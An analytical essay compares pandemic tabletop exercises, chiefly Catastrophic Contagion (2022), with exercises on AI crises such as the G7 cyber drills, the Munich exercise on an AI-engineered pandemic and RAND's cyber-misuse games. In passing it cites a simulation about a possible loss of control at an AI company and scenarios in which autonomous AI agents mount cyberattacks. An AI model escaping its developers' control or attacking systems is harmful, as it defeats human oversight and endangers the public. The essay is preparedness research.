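# The 2022 Catastrophic Contagion Exercise as a Model for AI Crisis Exercises with Government Leaders

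## How Catastrophic Contagion was run and what it concluded

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Catastrophic Contagion, a pandemic exercise, in Brussels on 23 October 2022 with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Current and former ministers and health officials had to say how they would respond to Severe Epidemic Enterovirus Respiratory Syndrome (SEERS), a fictional disease that mostly harmed children. The scenario did not involve artificial intelligence (AI). But the exercise is a useful precedent for AI crisis exercises with government leaders because it put senior people in a fast-moving emergency with poor information, and the organisers published enough material for outsiders to judge the design.

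### Tabletop exercises and their purpose

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants say what they would decide as a fictional crisis unfolds, without moving any real forces or services. Organisers usually divide the story into moves, which are stages set at one date in the scenario. In each move, participants get new facts and must make decisions before the story jumps to a later date. Each new piece of information, such as a news film or a case count, is called an inject. In *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*, Stern contrasts tabletops with functional exercises, in which people do the work itself, such as transporting stockpiled supplies or caring for pretend patients. Jennifer Nuzzo, director of Brown University's Pandemic Center, told Stern that many failings in the COVID-19 response came from doing too few functional exercises. A tabletop may well reveal that the people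 in charge disagree about what to do, but it will not reveal that the masks in a warehouse have deteriorated.

Some agencies use tabletop exercises to test their own procedures. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes one that the spokesperson's office of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency ran using a format from WHO's exercise manual. Staff worked through a problem statement, injects and a closing debriefing. They wanted to learn whether the procedure for each alert level worked and who was responsible for what, and to finish with a list of things to fix.

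The Johns Hopkins exercises have a looser aim. Eric Toner, a senior scholar at the Center, called them "primarily educational tools" in ContagionLive's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* (2019). The Center similarly told the Associated Press that the 2022 exercise was meant to highlight gaps in preparedness and generate ideas for what countries could do now, according to an AP fact check that Dalal (2024) reposted as *Fictional virus created for training exercise, not another pandemic*. An exercise can meet that goal without finding faults in any government's plan.

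### The earlier Johns Hopkins exercises

The Center lists four predecessors in *Tabletop Exercises*. Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001, simulated three meetings of the US National Security Council after a covert smallpox attack. Atlantic Storm, in January 2005, simulated a summit of transatlantic leaders responding to a bioterrorist attack. Clade X, held in Washington in May 2018, was again set in the National Security Council. The Center's *Clade X* says that prominent figures played ten US government leaders, and PreventionWeb reports that the engineered virus in the scenario killed 150 million people within a year. Event 201, held in New York in October 2019, presented officials, business leaders and academics with a scenario in which a coronavirus killed 65 million people in eighteen months.

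The World Economic Forum co-hosted Event 201, and much of that exercise concerned how global businesses and governments could work together to limit economic and social damage. For Catastrophic Contagion in 2022, WHO replaced the Forum as partner, corporate executives were mostly absent, and the players acted as an emergency health advisory board to WHO. Five of the eight countries named in the Center's description are African, whereas Dark Winter and Clade X had presented a pandemic from Washington's point of view.

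The 2022 players also had less power in their roles. The National Security Council advises a US president who can suspend flights, but an advisory board to WHO can only make recommendations, and national governments then decide about their own borders and schools. The players could therefore take a position on closing schools without having to answer to parents, even within the scenario.

### Format, money and materials

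The exercise opened the eighteenth annual Grand Challenges meeting, a gathering of global health funders, researchers and policymakers that ran from 23 to 26 October. The European Commission co-hosted the meeting, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *Event Summary*. Macky Sall, then president of Senegal, told the meeting that countries remained unprepared. Ursula von der Leyen (2022), president of the Commission, began her speech there on 24 October by greeting Belgium's prime minister, Alexander De Croo. None of the three appears on the exercise's participant list.

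In August 2022, about two months before the event, the Gates Foundation (2022) committed $671,845 to a grantee in Baltimore to design and conduct the exercise. The grant's term was fifteen months, so the money probably covered more than the one day in Brussels. The Center's acknowledgements, which give some idea of how such a sum is spent, name thirteen of its own people, two from the foundation, and one each from Interface Media Group and Empire Entertainment.

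The Center's page *Catastrophic Contagion* describes the exercise as a series of simulated advisory board meetings on an epidemic that grew into a pandemic. *Simulation was not prep for a planned 2025 pandemic* (Cercone, 2023) reports that fictional newscasts about an outbreak in 2025 supplied at least some of the injects. The Center has written little about the others. It also built the Clade X exercise, so its *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (2022) give a more detailed view of the method.

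In one part of Clade X, players learn that US airports are screening passengers on direct flights from Germany and Venezuela for fever. The organisers ask what worries them most. The players then get a second bulletin from an invented news channel and a staff briefing dated 15 May. According to the briefing, screening may miss people who have mild disease or are still incubating it. Australia, China and Singapore have already suspended travel from both countries, and 65% of the US public wants to do the same. But the US has $170 billion in annual trade with Germany and receives 40,000 travellers from there each week, and a suspension would violate WHO and World Trade Organization agreements. The players must then advise the President on what to do. The briefing is well designed because it includes the drawbacks of both choices but leaves out the most helpful number, how many infected passengers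 screening misses.

A drawback of using news films as injects is that they have to be made in advance, so the organisers of Catastrophic Contagion had probably settled the course of the outbreak before the exercise began. Participants could argue for closing schools, but they were unlikely to see a closure change the next day's case count.

The Center's director, Tom Inglesby, and Anita Cicero, another of its leaders, appear among the participants. The Center's written account doesn't give their roles, but they most likely led the discussion. Afterwards the Center published three videos: a film of the exercise, a highlights reel, and a short piece for use in presentations called "The Value of Exercises". In one video on the site, Poh Lian Lim, a Singaporean infectious disease physician who took part, compares exercises to inoculation, because most people respond badly to rare, catastrophic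 events. The films allowed a much larger audience to learn from a session for about a dozen people, but people also used the footage to make false claims that the organisers were planning a real pandemic.

### Who sat at the table

The organisers mention ten "current and former Health Ministers and senior public health officials" and Bill Gates. The Center's biographies cover fourteen people, or twelve without Inglesby and Cicero, which is one more than the organisers' count.

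| Participant | Post around October 2022 | Earlier office |
|---|---|---|
| Awa Marie Coll Seck (Senegal) | Minister of State to the President; chair of the national committee on transparency in extractive industries | Minister of Health, twice |
| Luis Gomes Sambo (Angola) | Honorary professor, University of Hull | Minister of Health; WHO regional director for Africa |
| Muhammad Ali Pate (Nigeria) | Professor, Harvard | Minister of state for health |
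| Tolbert Nyenswah (Liberia) | Senior research associate, Johns Hopkins | Deputy minister of health; Ebola incident manager |
| Donald Kaberuka (Rwanda) | Chair of the Global Fund's board; head of an advisory firm | Finance minister; president of the African Development Bank |
| K. VijayRaghavan (India) | Research professor | Principal Scientific Adviser to the government, until April 2022 |
| Poh Lian Lim (Singapore) | Chair of the vaccine allocation group for COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing scheme | WHO and UN advisory posts |
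| Johanna Hanefeld (Germany) | Head of international health protection, Robert Koch Institute | – |
| Tom Frieden (US) | President of Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation | Director, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Mark Dybul (US) | Professor, Georgetown; biotech chief executive | US Global AIDS Coordinator; head of the Global Fund |
| Mike Ryan (WHO) | Head of WHO's Health Emergencies Programme | Earlier WHO emergency posts |
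| Bill Gates | Co-chair of the Gates Foundation | – |

The biographies are undated, but Grand Challenges' *Pandemic Prep Exercise* (2022), the record of a panel held two days after the exercise, confirms the posts of Hanefeld and Ryan. The ten are one national from each of the eight countries that the Center names, plus the two Americans.

None of the twelve was a sitting health minister. Coll Seck was a sitting minister but no longer held the health portfolio, and Sambo and Pate had left their ministries for universities. The word "current" in the organisers' description is true of some officials, such as Hanefeld, but is misleading if applied to "Health Ministers". Stern writes that current and former foreign ministers took part, which must be a mistake, since no biography mentions that office.

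Catastrophic Contagion was an exercise for very experienced former leaders and senior officials, and calling it a leader-level exercise overstates it. Exercise designers use the word "principal" for a person who holds the power to decide in real life, not an adviser or a former office-holder. The players' biographies show no principal for the questions that mattered most in Brussels, which were about borders and schools. Ryan came closest to playing himself, because he would have run WHO's response in a real outbreak. The series has long cast people who used to hold power. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* names Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former head of WHO, among the players in the early exercises. Sitting ministers can be recruited for such exercises. In May 2022, five months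 before Brussels, the health ministers of the G7 countries took part in an exercise on a smallpox-like pandemic, as the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, reports.

### The SEERS scenario

In the scenario, a new enterovirus breaks out in South America in 2025, in Brazil by most accounts. An enterovirus was a sensible choice. Science Feedback's *Simulation exercises such as "Catastrophic Contagion" are a normal part of pandemic* (2023) explains that enteroviruses are extremely common, spread easily and especially affect children. Most infections are mild, but some enteroviruses can invade the nervous system, and polio is the best-known result. At first the epidemic stays in one part of the world, and the advisers can still hope to contain it. Then it spreads quickly across borders and becomes a pandemic with a higher fatality rate than COVID-19, and children and young people are affected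 most severely.

The Western Standard reports that by the end of the scenario, SEERS has caused about 1 billion cases and 20 million deaths, 15 million of them among children. That implies about 2% of cases are fatal. Many survivors have paralysis or brain damage. The Center's written account gives no death toll, so these figures come from press reports. The Center stresses that the inputs to its modelling were fictional, so the toll is not an estimate of what a real enterovirus would do.

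SEERS killed fewer than a third as many people as the virus in Event 201 and fewer than a seventh as many as Clade X. The organisers had evidently stopped relying on the death toll to make the choices hard, and instead changed who died. That was a sound decision for an audience in 2022. Everyone at the table had formed opinions on what worked while living through a pandemic that was most dangerous to the old, and a disease of children tested those opinions.

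### What divided the participants

The group disagreed about whether countries should restrict travel and whether they should close schools to contain a serious new epidemic that mainly affected children. Inglesby told the Grand Challenges meeting later that week that leaders who had been through COVID-19 still held "opposing and even contrasting views" on fundamental policy decisions.

Players in Clade X had faced almost the same dilemma over travel in 2018, and several years of evidence from COVID-19 had not produced agreement. SEERS changed the balance of the argument over schools. Closures during COVID-19 disrupted children's schooling largely to protect older people, while closures in the SEERS scenario would protect the children themselves. A minister who opposed closures in 2020 could therefore consistently favour them here. The dispute led the Center to ask more broadly whether countries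 should act earlier and more forcefully than they did against COVID-19 if a future pandemic is much more lethal or strikes mostly children, and which measures they should use.

Some participants found it hard to treat that question as new. Toner told Stern that they "kept coming back to" what they had done during COVID. His remark is especially useful because it describes how the participants reasoned, which the organisers could not have scripted.

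The disagreement is credible evidence that a cabinet would probably not agree either, because the participants had close professional ties. Nyenswah worked at Johns Hopkins, and Coll Seck sat on the board of Frieden's organisation. But the Center's written account leaves out who took which side, why, and whether anyone changed their mind. The exercise also ran only once, with one group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the split came from the problem and how much from the choice of participants.

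### The four published lessons

The Center drew four lessons, and they rest on the play to very different degrees.

The best-supported conclusion is that leaders should prepare now for hard decisions on limited information in the first days of an outbreak. The disagreement over travel and schools shows that those decisions remain open. The Center also argues that political leaders must join health leaders in exercises, and the guest list is almost enough to support this, since the people who would have to order a closure were missing. The Center further argues that there may be a brief window in which bold action can stop an epidemic at its source, but the exercise assumed this from the start. The foundation's grant had described a "pandemic containment simulation" in August, two months before the exercise, and discussing an invented virus cannot establish that early travel restrictions would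 have contained it.

The Center also wants a global network of professional public health leaders who would help one another during epidemics and seek scientific consensus. It links this to a "Pandemic Corps" that came up in the exercise, but does not say whether a participant proposed the corps or the organisers scripted it. Inglesby told the meeting about a different idea, a large reserve of experts who could fly in and help countries in need. The exercise gives the network only mixed support. A standing network might have worked through the school question in advance, but a dozen eminent people with time to talk had just failed to agree on it, and it is not obvious why a larger group would do better. The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network also already exists and has responded to hundreds of outbreaks. Ryan was a founding member, and Lim had served on its steering committee. The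 Center must therefore be making the narrower claim that no such network exists for the national leaders of preparedness and response.

In its lesson on trust and misinformation, the Center argues that countries should build trust in public health and prepare for false health messages with their own laws and procedures, since WHO cannot stop such messages alone. Anyone who had followed the COVID-19 pandemic could have written this before the exercise. According to Stern, the organisers put misinformation and resistance to public health measures into the scenario, so their appearance among the results is not new information. The published lessons don't include any evidence of which countermeasures the participants trusted, which would have been a real finding.

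The call for fairer sharing of scarce supplies also concerned a topic that was already on the agenda of Inglesby's team. The Center writes that public health leaders still lack confidence in the current ways of allocating vaccines and treatments, and that regions with poor infrastructure need their own capacity to make, distribute and administer them. The team had helped to run an exercise on the rapid development and equitable distribution of vaccines at the Munich Security Conference in February 2022, eight months before Catastrophic Contagion. The discussion at Catastrophic Contagion may still have been well informed, since the chair of COVAX's allocation group was present.

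Pearce (2019) had already written in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*, an article for Johns Hopkins' own news site, that the lesson of every fictional pandemic from the Center "is the same": the world is nowhere near prepared. Repeating a known lesson is fine in a teaching exercise, as it is in a fire drill. But a planner who wants to learn something new would do better to look first at the disputes in Brussels and Toner's remark about COVID habits, and then at the list of recommendations.

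The Center's page for Catastrophic Contagion offers films and a summary of lessons, but no formal evaluation or after-action report, which is a written account of what an exercise showed, ideally with a person responsible and a deadline for fixing each problem. The closest public equivalent was a panel on 25 October titled "Where Do We Go From Here?". Inglesby moderated it, and the panellists were Hanefeld and Ryan, who had both played in the exercise, and Valerie Nkamgang Bemo of the Gates Foundation, which had funded it. For Clade X, the Center had at least issued a document on the exercise's format and design, which PreventionWeb's *Clade X exercise* describes. The Catastrophic Contagion page has no comparable document and no measure of what participants knew or intended before and after they played.

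## Calls for AI exercises, and the 2025 Munich exercise on an AI-made pandemic

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors agreed in October 2026 to hold tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use AI. Their plan concerns the financial system and involves the authorities that would handle a real attack, whereas Catastrophic Contagion had no players with power over borders or schools. An exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 was much closer to the 2022 format, because it gave a small group of senior people a fictional pandemic that extremists had made with the help of AI.

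### The G7 plan

The ministers approved the plan in Bangkok, where they met alongside the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told journalists that the ministers' deputies had already discussed the idea, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026). The exercises will simulate AI-driven attacks and test how financial authorities respond. An official at Japan's finance ministry said that governments would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial institutions may join, depending on the scenario.

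This aim is closer to that of the Korean disease agency, which wanted a list of things to fix, than to that of the Johns Hopkins teaching exercises. It should also make the G7 exercises easier to judge, since one can check whether the manuals changed afterwards.

On 18 May 2026, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) finished an exercise in which finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities responded to a large simulated cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions. The exercise tested improvements identified in earlier simulations, and the group now has a strategy for holding exercises more often. The next day in Paris, the ministers and governors agreed that their experts should exchange more information about the most advanced AI models, according to the *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026). They were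 reacting to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software.

Katayama later described a problem that would suit an exercise well. Advanced models may find more weaknesses than a bank can repair, so it must choose which to repair first. In Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), she advises banks to identify the critical areas beforehand, such as measures against deposit outflows. By October the problem was more pressing. Colliander cites an IMF finding that in over 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers barely had time to close a vulnerability before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier.

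The official wording on the exercises is more cautious than Katayama's. The communiqué from France, which held the G7 presidency, mentions a discussion of cyber risks from frontier AI and ways to strengthen "collective preparedness", as quoted in Radiocor's *G7*. The Italian news agency therefore judged that the communiqué only partly confirmed an earlier press report about tabletop exercises. Officials had not announced a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). They had not published the length or the scenarios either, according to InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026). A month later, Terrell's *G7 Rehearses for an AI Bank Robbery* (2026) described "global elites" seeking more control.

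The plan commits finance ministries and central banks to take part, but it does not guarantee that a minister or governor will. If only their staff play, the exercise can show whether the authorities know whom to call, but it will show little about whether ministers and governors would agree to suspend a payment system.

### Chatham House on preparing for an AI crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for preparation in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London think tank. They argue that US-China rivalry and weak international institutions have made binding agreements on AI close to impossible, but that a crisis could briefly change that. Governments that have prepared would then shape the new rules, and the others would have to accept them.

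The argument rests partly on three earlier crises: the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. The pandemic is a cautionary example because the global response was disjointed. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments do best after a crisis when they can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

Their summary mostly recommends preparations. Governments should draft treaty texts, open back-channels to rivals, give their AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response, agree on trigger conditions, and prepare ways to shut down a dangerous model. A trigger condition is an escalation threshold, the point at which an incident becomes a national crisis and the response begins. An exercise could test several of these steps cheaply. Ministers might receive an ambiguous report about a failing AI system and have to say whether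 the incident meets the threshold and who has the authority to order a shutdown.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to weaken vetoes and make coordination easier. The split over travel and schools in the Brussels exercise gives some reason to doubt this, and the Chatham House paper concedes that past crises have not reliably produced good governance.

### The Munich scenario

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation in Washington, ran the 2025 exercise with the Munich Security Conference. It was the fifth in their joint series on biological threats, and Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O’Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the fictional scenario, in which an extremist group with trained scientists uses AI tools to help engineer an enterovirus, then releases it in the invented country of Ankovia.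 The 14 participants followed the outbreak through three stages and were shown fictional news films during the exercise.

| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | Deaths as a share of cases | Topic for the players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5% | The virus, and the lack of safeguards on AI tools for biology |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7% | The risks and benefits of those tools |
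| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | 7.0% | How to prevent a repeat |

In July, 13 countries have cases and investigators suspect a deliberate release. By mid-August WHO has declared a pandemic emergency, and the authorities have identified the group and confirmed that it used AI tools. A year later, countries begin to distribute an effective vaccine.

Cases grow 6.6-fold in the 28 days between the first two dates, doubling about every ten days. Deaths double about every eight days. A cabinet that meets weekly would get one meeting, or at most two, before the outbreak doubled. It would also struggle to tell whether its decision had worked, since people in the scenario fall ill four days after infection and testing takes more time. A government that waited for investigators to name the culprits before acting could face more than six times as many cases as in July.

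The early figures would also mislead ministers. In July, 1.5% of known cases have ended in death, less than a quarter of the final share. The share rises because deaths lag behind infections and hospitals run out of ventilators. In Deloitte's model for the exercise, one infected person in ten needs a ventilator. Of those, 95% survive if they get one and none survive if they don't. The disease kills about 1.5% of the people it infects while there are enough ventilators, and up to 10% when there are none.

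The model gives the Americas about 221,000 ventilators and Africa about 36,000, although Africa has more people. Political leaders with spare ventilators in July would face a very hard decision about whether to send them abroad, because their own hospitals might need them in August. An exercise with health ministers could have spent a whole move on that decision, but the Munich exercise covered the AI tools and their safeguards.

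The scenario also skips the period in which governments would have made most of their decisions. More than 99.9% of the deaths occur in the year between the August 2026 and August 2027 moves. In the model, measures such as distancing and masks reduce transmission by 40% from day 30, and a vaccine arrives on day 400. The measures were preset in Munich, although whether to impose them was the kind of question that divided the players in Brussels.

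### Munich compared with Brussels

Both exercises brought together about a dozen eminent people at an international gathering and showed them an enterovirus outbreak that became a pandemic. The Munich virus infected fewer people than SEERS but killed three times as many, and unlike SEERS, it struck all ages equally.

The Brussels exercise had a stronger government presence than the Munich one. None of the 14 participants in Munich was a serving minister, and the only one with an obvious government post was Colonel Roman Woelfel, who directs the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and companies, and several had held high office. The co-chairs were Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary who leads NTI, and Wolfgang Ischinger, a retired German ambassador.

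The Munich group was better suited to a technical subject. It included two people from the synthetic DNA maker Twist Bioscience, the head of Accenture's AI work for health and defence, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing. But nobody on the participant list worked for a company that trains the most advanced AI models. That is a serious omission in an exercise about AI misuse, because such a company would hold much of the evidence in a real investigation and have to carry out many of the safeguards.

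The players' roles differed even more. In Brussels they advised WHO during the emergency. In Munich they discussed the technology for the first two moves, and in the last one they became members of an international commission of inquiry. The commission had to assess six ways to prevent the misuse of AI tools for biology and say whether governments should adopt, reject or explore each. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for this kind of opportunity after a crisis, and it is sensible to rehearse it. But it tests players' opinions about policy, which they can give at leisure. A planner who wants to see how leaders behave under pressure will learn more from the Brussels format, or from the exercises in which RAND, a US research institute, has players act as a cabinet.

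The Munich exercise is the better model for reporting. Severance and colleagues set out how the group rated each safeguard and where its members disagreed, and they published the assumptions behind the outbreak model. The Johns Hopkins Center published films and a list of lessons. The Munich report shares one weakness with the Brussels material, in that it does not attribute views to named people. It also uses words like "several" and "most" instead of vote counts.

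### What the commission thought of the safeguards

The participants rated managed access highest. Under this approach, developers of biological AI tools check who their users are, with stricter checks for more dangerous tools. A low-risk tool might require only registration, while a high-risk one would require proof of scientific credentials and details of the project. The participants considered managed access moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if developers do it properly. Several worried about fairness to researchers in poorer regions. Others pointed out that academics value open sharing, and suggested that managed access could keep many of its benefits.

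Incentives also had support, especially at national level. A research funder could, for example, make safe practice a condition of its grants. Opinions were more mixed on built-in screening, which checks a tool's output for dangerous designs and, if it finds any, withholds the output or sends it to a human reviewer. Most participants thought screening could be valuable but rated its feasibility as only medium. Several considered the present technology immature, and one said the tools "aren't very good", but several others were more optimistic.

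Codes of conduct would be easy to introduce, but some participants doubted that they would deter a determined attacker and warned of "security theater". Participants disagreed sharply about punishments such as sanctions and prosecution. Some valued them as a deterrent, and others doubted that countries could ever agree on how to enforce them.

Participants gave the lowest rating to controls on the data that developers use to train biological models. Most wanted to reject these controls or explore them only in very limited contexts, mainly because so much biological data is already public. But the proposal covered only data that is not yet public or does not yet exist, and Severance and colleagues acknowledge that the group hardly discussed such data. The low rating is therefore weak evidence against the proposal, and participants might have answered differently if a facilitator had read out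 the definition again.

### Agreement, dissent and the organisers' recommendations

The participants agreed that the scenario was realistic and that governments should act soon. They recalled the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, whose biological weapons programmes failed mainly because they lacked expertise or the authorities intervened, and they feared that AI could supply some of the missing expertise. Their informed opinion deserves weight, but the exercise could not test it because the organisers had written a scenario in which the attack succeeds.

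Despite the consensus, participants disagreed about how much AI would help attackers and who would benefit most. Some argued that AI does little to remove the practical obstacles, because an attacker still needs equipment, materials and hands-on skill. One thought that states need AI less because they rarely lack expertise. Another suggested that AI would most improve small groups' ability to attack and states' ability to defend themselves, since states can use it to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines faster. If that is right, an AI-bio exercise should let players use AI in the response too. The Munich scenario did this to a small extent, by having AI speed up work on the vaccine.

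The group wanted developers of biological AI tools to lead in setting norms, and several participants cited the DNA synthesis industry as a good example of voluntary screening. Two of the 14 participants worked in that industry, so they knew the subject well but also had an interest in voluntary rules. Other participants feared that AI would advance too quickly for scientists to regulate themselves.

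The participants wanted an official forum for AI-bio risks but had little interest in a new treaty regime. They thought that WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention lacked the technical expertise and could not adapt quickly enough. The forum would, among other things, discuss which AI capability levels should trigger immediate intervention, much as escalation thresholds do for outbreaks. But the group did not have to set such a level, and a move that required a specific number or test would have shown how far they agreed.

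O'Prey and Teran's short summary for NTI, also titled *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, lists the findings but omits the ratings and disagreements, which are the most useful parts for an exercise planner. It also recommends funding research on safeguards, setting up national AI safety institutes that cover biology, sharing best practice through a global platform, and using AI to strengthen biological defences. In the full report, Severance and colleagues say these proposals are their own and may not reflect the participants' views. This matters most for the global platform, because the example they want governments to support is a forum that NTI established.

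## Designing a ministerial exercise for an AI crisis

Ministers in an AI crisis would have to act for a government, which the players in Brussels and Munich never had to do. Three RAND Europe exercises came much closer by having senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members whose government had backed the AI model that criminals were misusing. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported the findings in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

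### The RAND Europe exercises

Each session had 15 to 20 players and two moves. In the first move, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second move, an equally capable competing model with few safety constraints appears. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so its developer cannot withdraw it.

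The second move is the best part of the design because it shows players how many of their plans relied on the company's help. In the first move, ministers can press one company to restrict access or tighten its safeguards. In the second, they face an open-weight model and no longer have that option.

Seven issues dominated the discussions, and the officials identified six priorities for preparation. The table pairs them where a priority seems to address an issue.

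| Issue in the discussions | Matching priority |
|---|---|
| When do AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis? | Escalation thresholds agreed in advance |
| How can the state act against a company that it has backed? | Regular flows of information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage |
| How can ministers manage a risk that they cannot reliably measure? | Independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks |
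| How can they prevent misuse of an open-weight model? | – |
| How should they protect critical infrastructure? | Systematic reviews of how exposed it is to AI-enabled attacks |
| Should they share threat intelligence with a few allies, or widely and even with possible adversaries? | International arrangements that can start quickly |
| How can they use the crisis to improve institutions? | – |

The sixth priority was crisis communication. Players found it more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical information than to issue broad warnings or stay silent. They named no priority specific to open-weight models, although better evaluation and stronger defences would limit the damage.

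The dispute over the crisis threshold is probably the most useful finding, because the script did not call for it. The organisers had written in the state-backed company and the open-weight rival, so the officials were bound to discuss them. But the officials spent the session arguing about whether there was a crisis because they had no agreed threshold, and this left them less time to respond.

That result also supports keeping the Brussels format, because an AI crisis would likewise begin with hard decisions on limited information. Exercises may be more valuable for AI than for pandemics, because governments have fewer plans for an AI crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Peter Huang, who took part, said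 there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

### Getting ministers into the room

RAND Europe's players were officials standing in for ministers, which probably made the question of the state-backed company easier for them. An official can say in a closed room that the government backed the wrong firm, but the minister who announced the funding would have a career to protect.

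Many AI exercises rely on stand-ins for government leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises on a huge cyberattack by AI agents, programs that can act without human direction. The 50 players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, but only seven were current or former principals. One of the four groups had no principals, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised a given issue but not which ones, so readers cannot tell whether the principals saw the crisis differently.

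The surest way to get principals to take part is to hold the exercise at a meeting they already attend. In May 2017, Germany included a four-hour exercise on a respiratory epidemic in the first meeting of G20 health ministers in Berlin. According to *The 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise Package* from the German Federal Ministry of Health, the 28 participants were the health ministers of the G20 and guest countries and representatives of international organisations, each of whom could bring one adviser. According to a background note from the G20 (2017), the organisers restricted access to create the atmosphere of a real crisis centre. They also kept the media out, and other delegation members watched by video link.

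The ministers were new to this kind of exercise, so the ministry briefed the G20's health working group three months beforehand and then sent out written material. The two moderators helped design the exercise and took part in two dry runs. An organiser who wants ministers to take part therefore has to start preparing well before sending the invitations.

Financial authorities regularly hold exercises for principals. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, planned one for 18 April 2026, to coincide with the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Washington. It covered how to wind up a failing global bank. The FDIC (2026) expected heads of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the US, the UK and the European Banking Union. The Single Resolution Board (2026), the EU authority that handles failing banks, announced that its chair,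 Dominique Laboureix, was taking part. The FDIC listed both "principals and senior officials" as participants, so some institutions may have sent deputies.

Attaching an exercise to a big event does not guarantee that leaders will take part, however. The presidents who spoke at the Grand Challenges meeting did not play in Catastrophic Contagion. The exercises in Berlin and Washington were part of the principals' own business, so colleagues would have noticed if a minister had skipped them.

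The best occasion for an AI crisis exercise is probably a scheduled meeting of the cabinet or national security council. The G7 finance ministers could use their own meetings for the exercises they have planned, but they have no authority over hospitals or power stations. A cabinet includes all the ministers who would have to agree.

### Choosing a body when AI has no WHO

Using an advisory board to WHO worked in the Brussels exercise because WHO already has a recognised role in an outbreak. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify WHO of health events that may matter internationally. This helps a great deal in the Berlin scenario, where a poor country declines outside support and opposes publicity about a deadly new disease, but WHO publishes the news anyway after a neighbour reports similar cases.

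No international body could do the same for an AI incident, and RAND Europe's players found that negotiations during the crisis were too slow. Organisers could invent a world AI agency for the exercise, but ministers would then be practising with help they would not get in a real crisis.

A national cabinet is a better choice because it can give orders and its members have to work out for themselves which governments to call. If several countries take part, each minister should represent their own government in a meeting that nobody has the authority to chair. If the scenario is an attack on banks, the organisers could instead use an existing group, such as the G7 Cyber Expert Group, whose member authorities have already practised together.

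An AI-made pandemic is a partial exception, because WHO would still have its usual role in the outbreak. Such scenarios have attracted senior players before. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, presented one to 24 leaders from security, health and technology alongside the Munich Security Conference. Players in a new exercise would still need powers that a health advisory board lacks. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which health ministers could oversee. But they also had to consider whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups, a decision that would fall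 largely to other ministers. Such an exercise could keep the Brussels board for the outbreak and add a cabinet to decide about the AI.

### Who holds the facts, and how fast they change

Health ministers get case counts from hospitals and laboratories that report to public authorities. In an AI crisis, a private developer would know the most about what its model can do and who has been using it. Players in RAND Europe's exercise had to rely on the developer's own risk assessments, which were voluntary and may have been biased.

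Governments differ in how well they could check such an account. According to *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, the UK has an institute built to test models, whereas the EU has legal authority but no trusted body able to evaluate sensitive frontier models. The developer may also be foreign. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the EU to reduce its dependence on American frontier models. Organisers should therefore choose the fictional company's nationality carefully. They can use a state-backed company to test whether ministers will admit a mistake, or a foreign one to test whether ministers have any influence over it.

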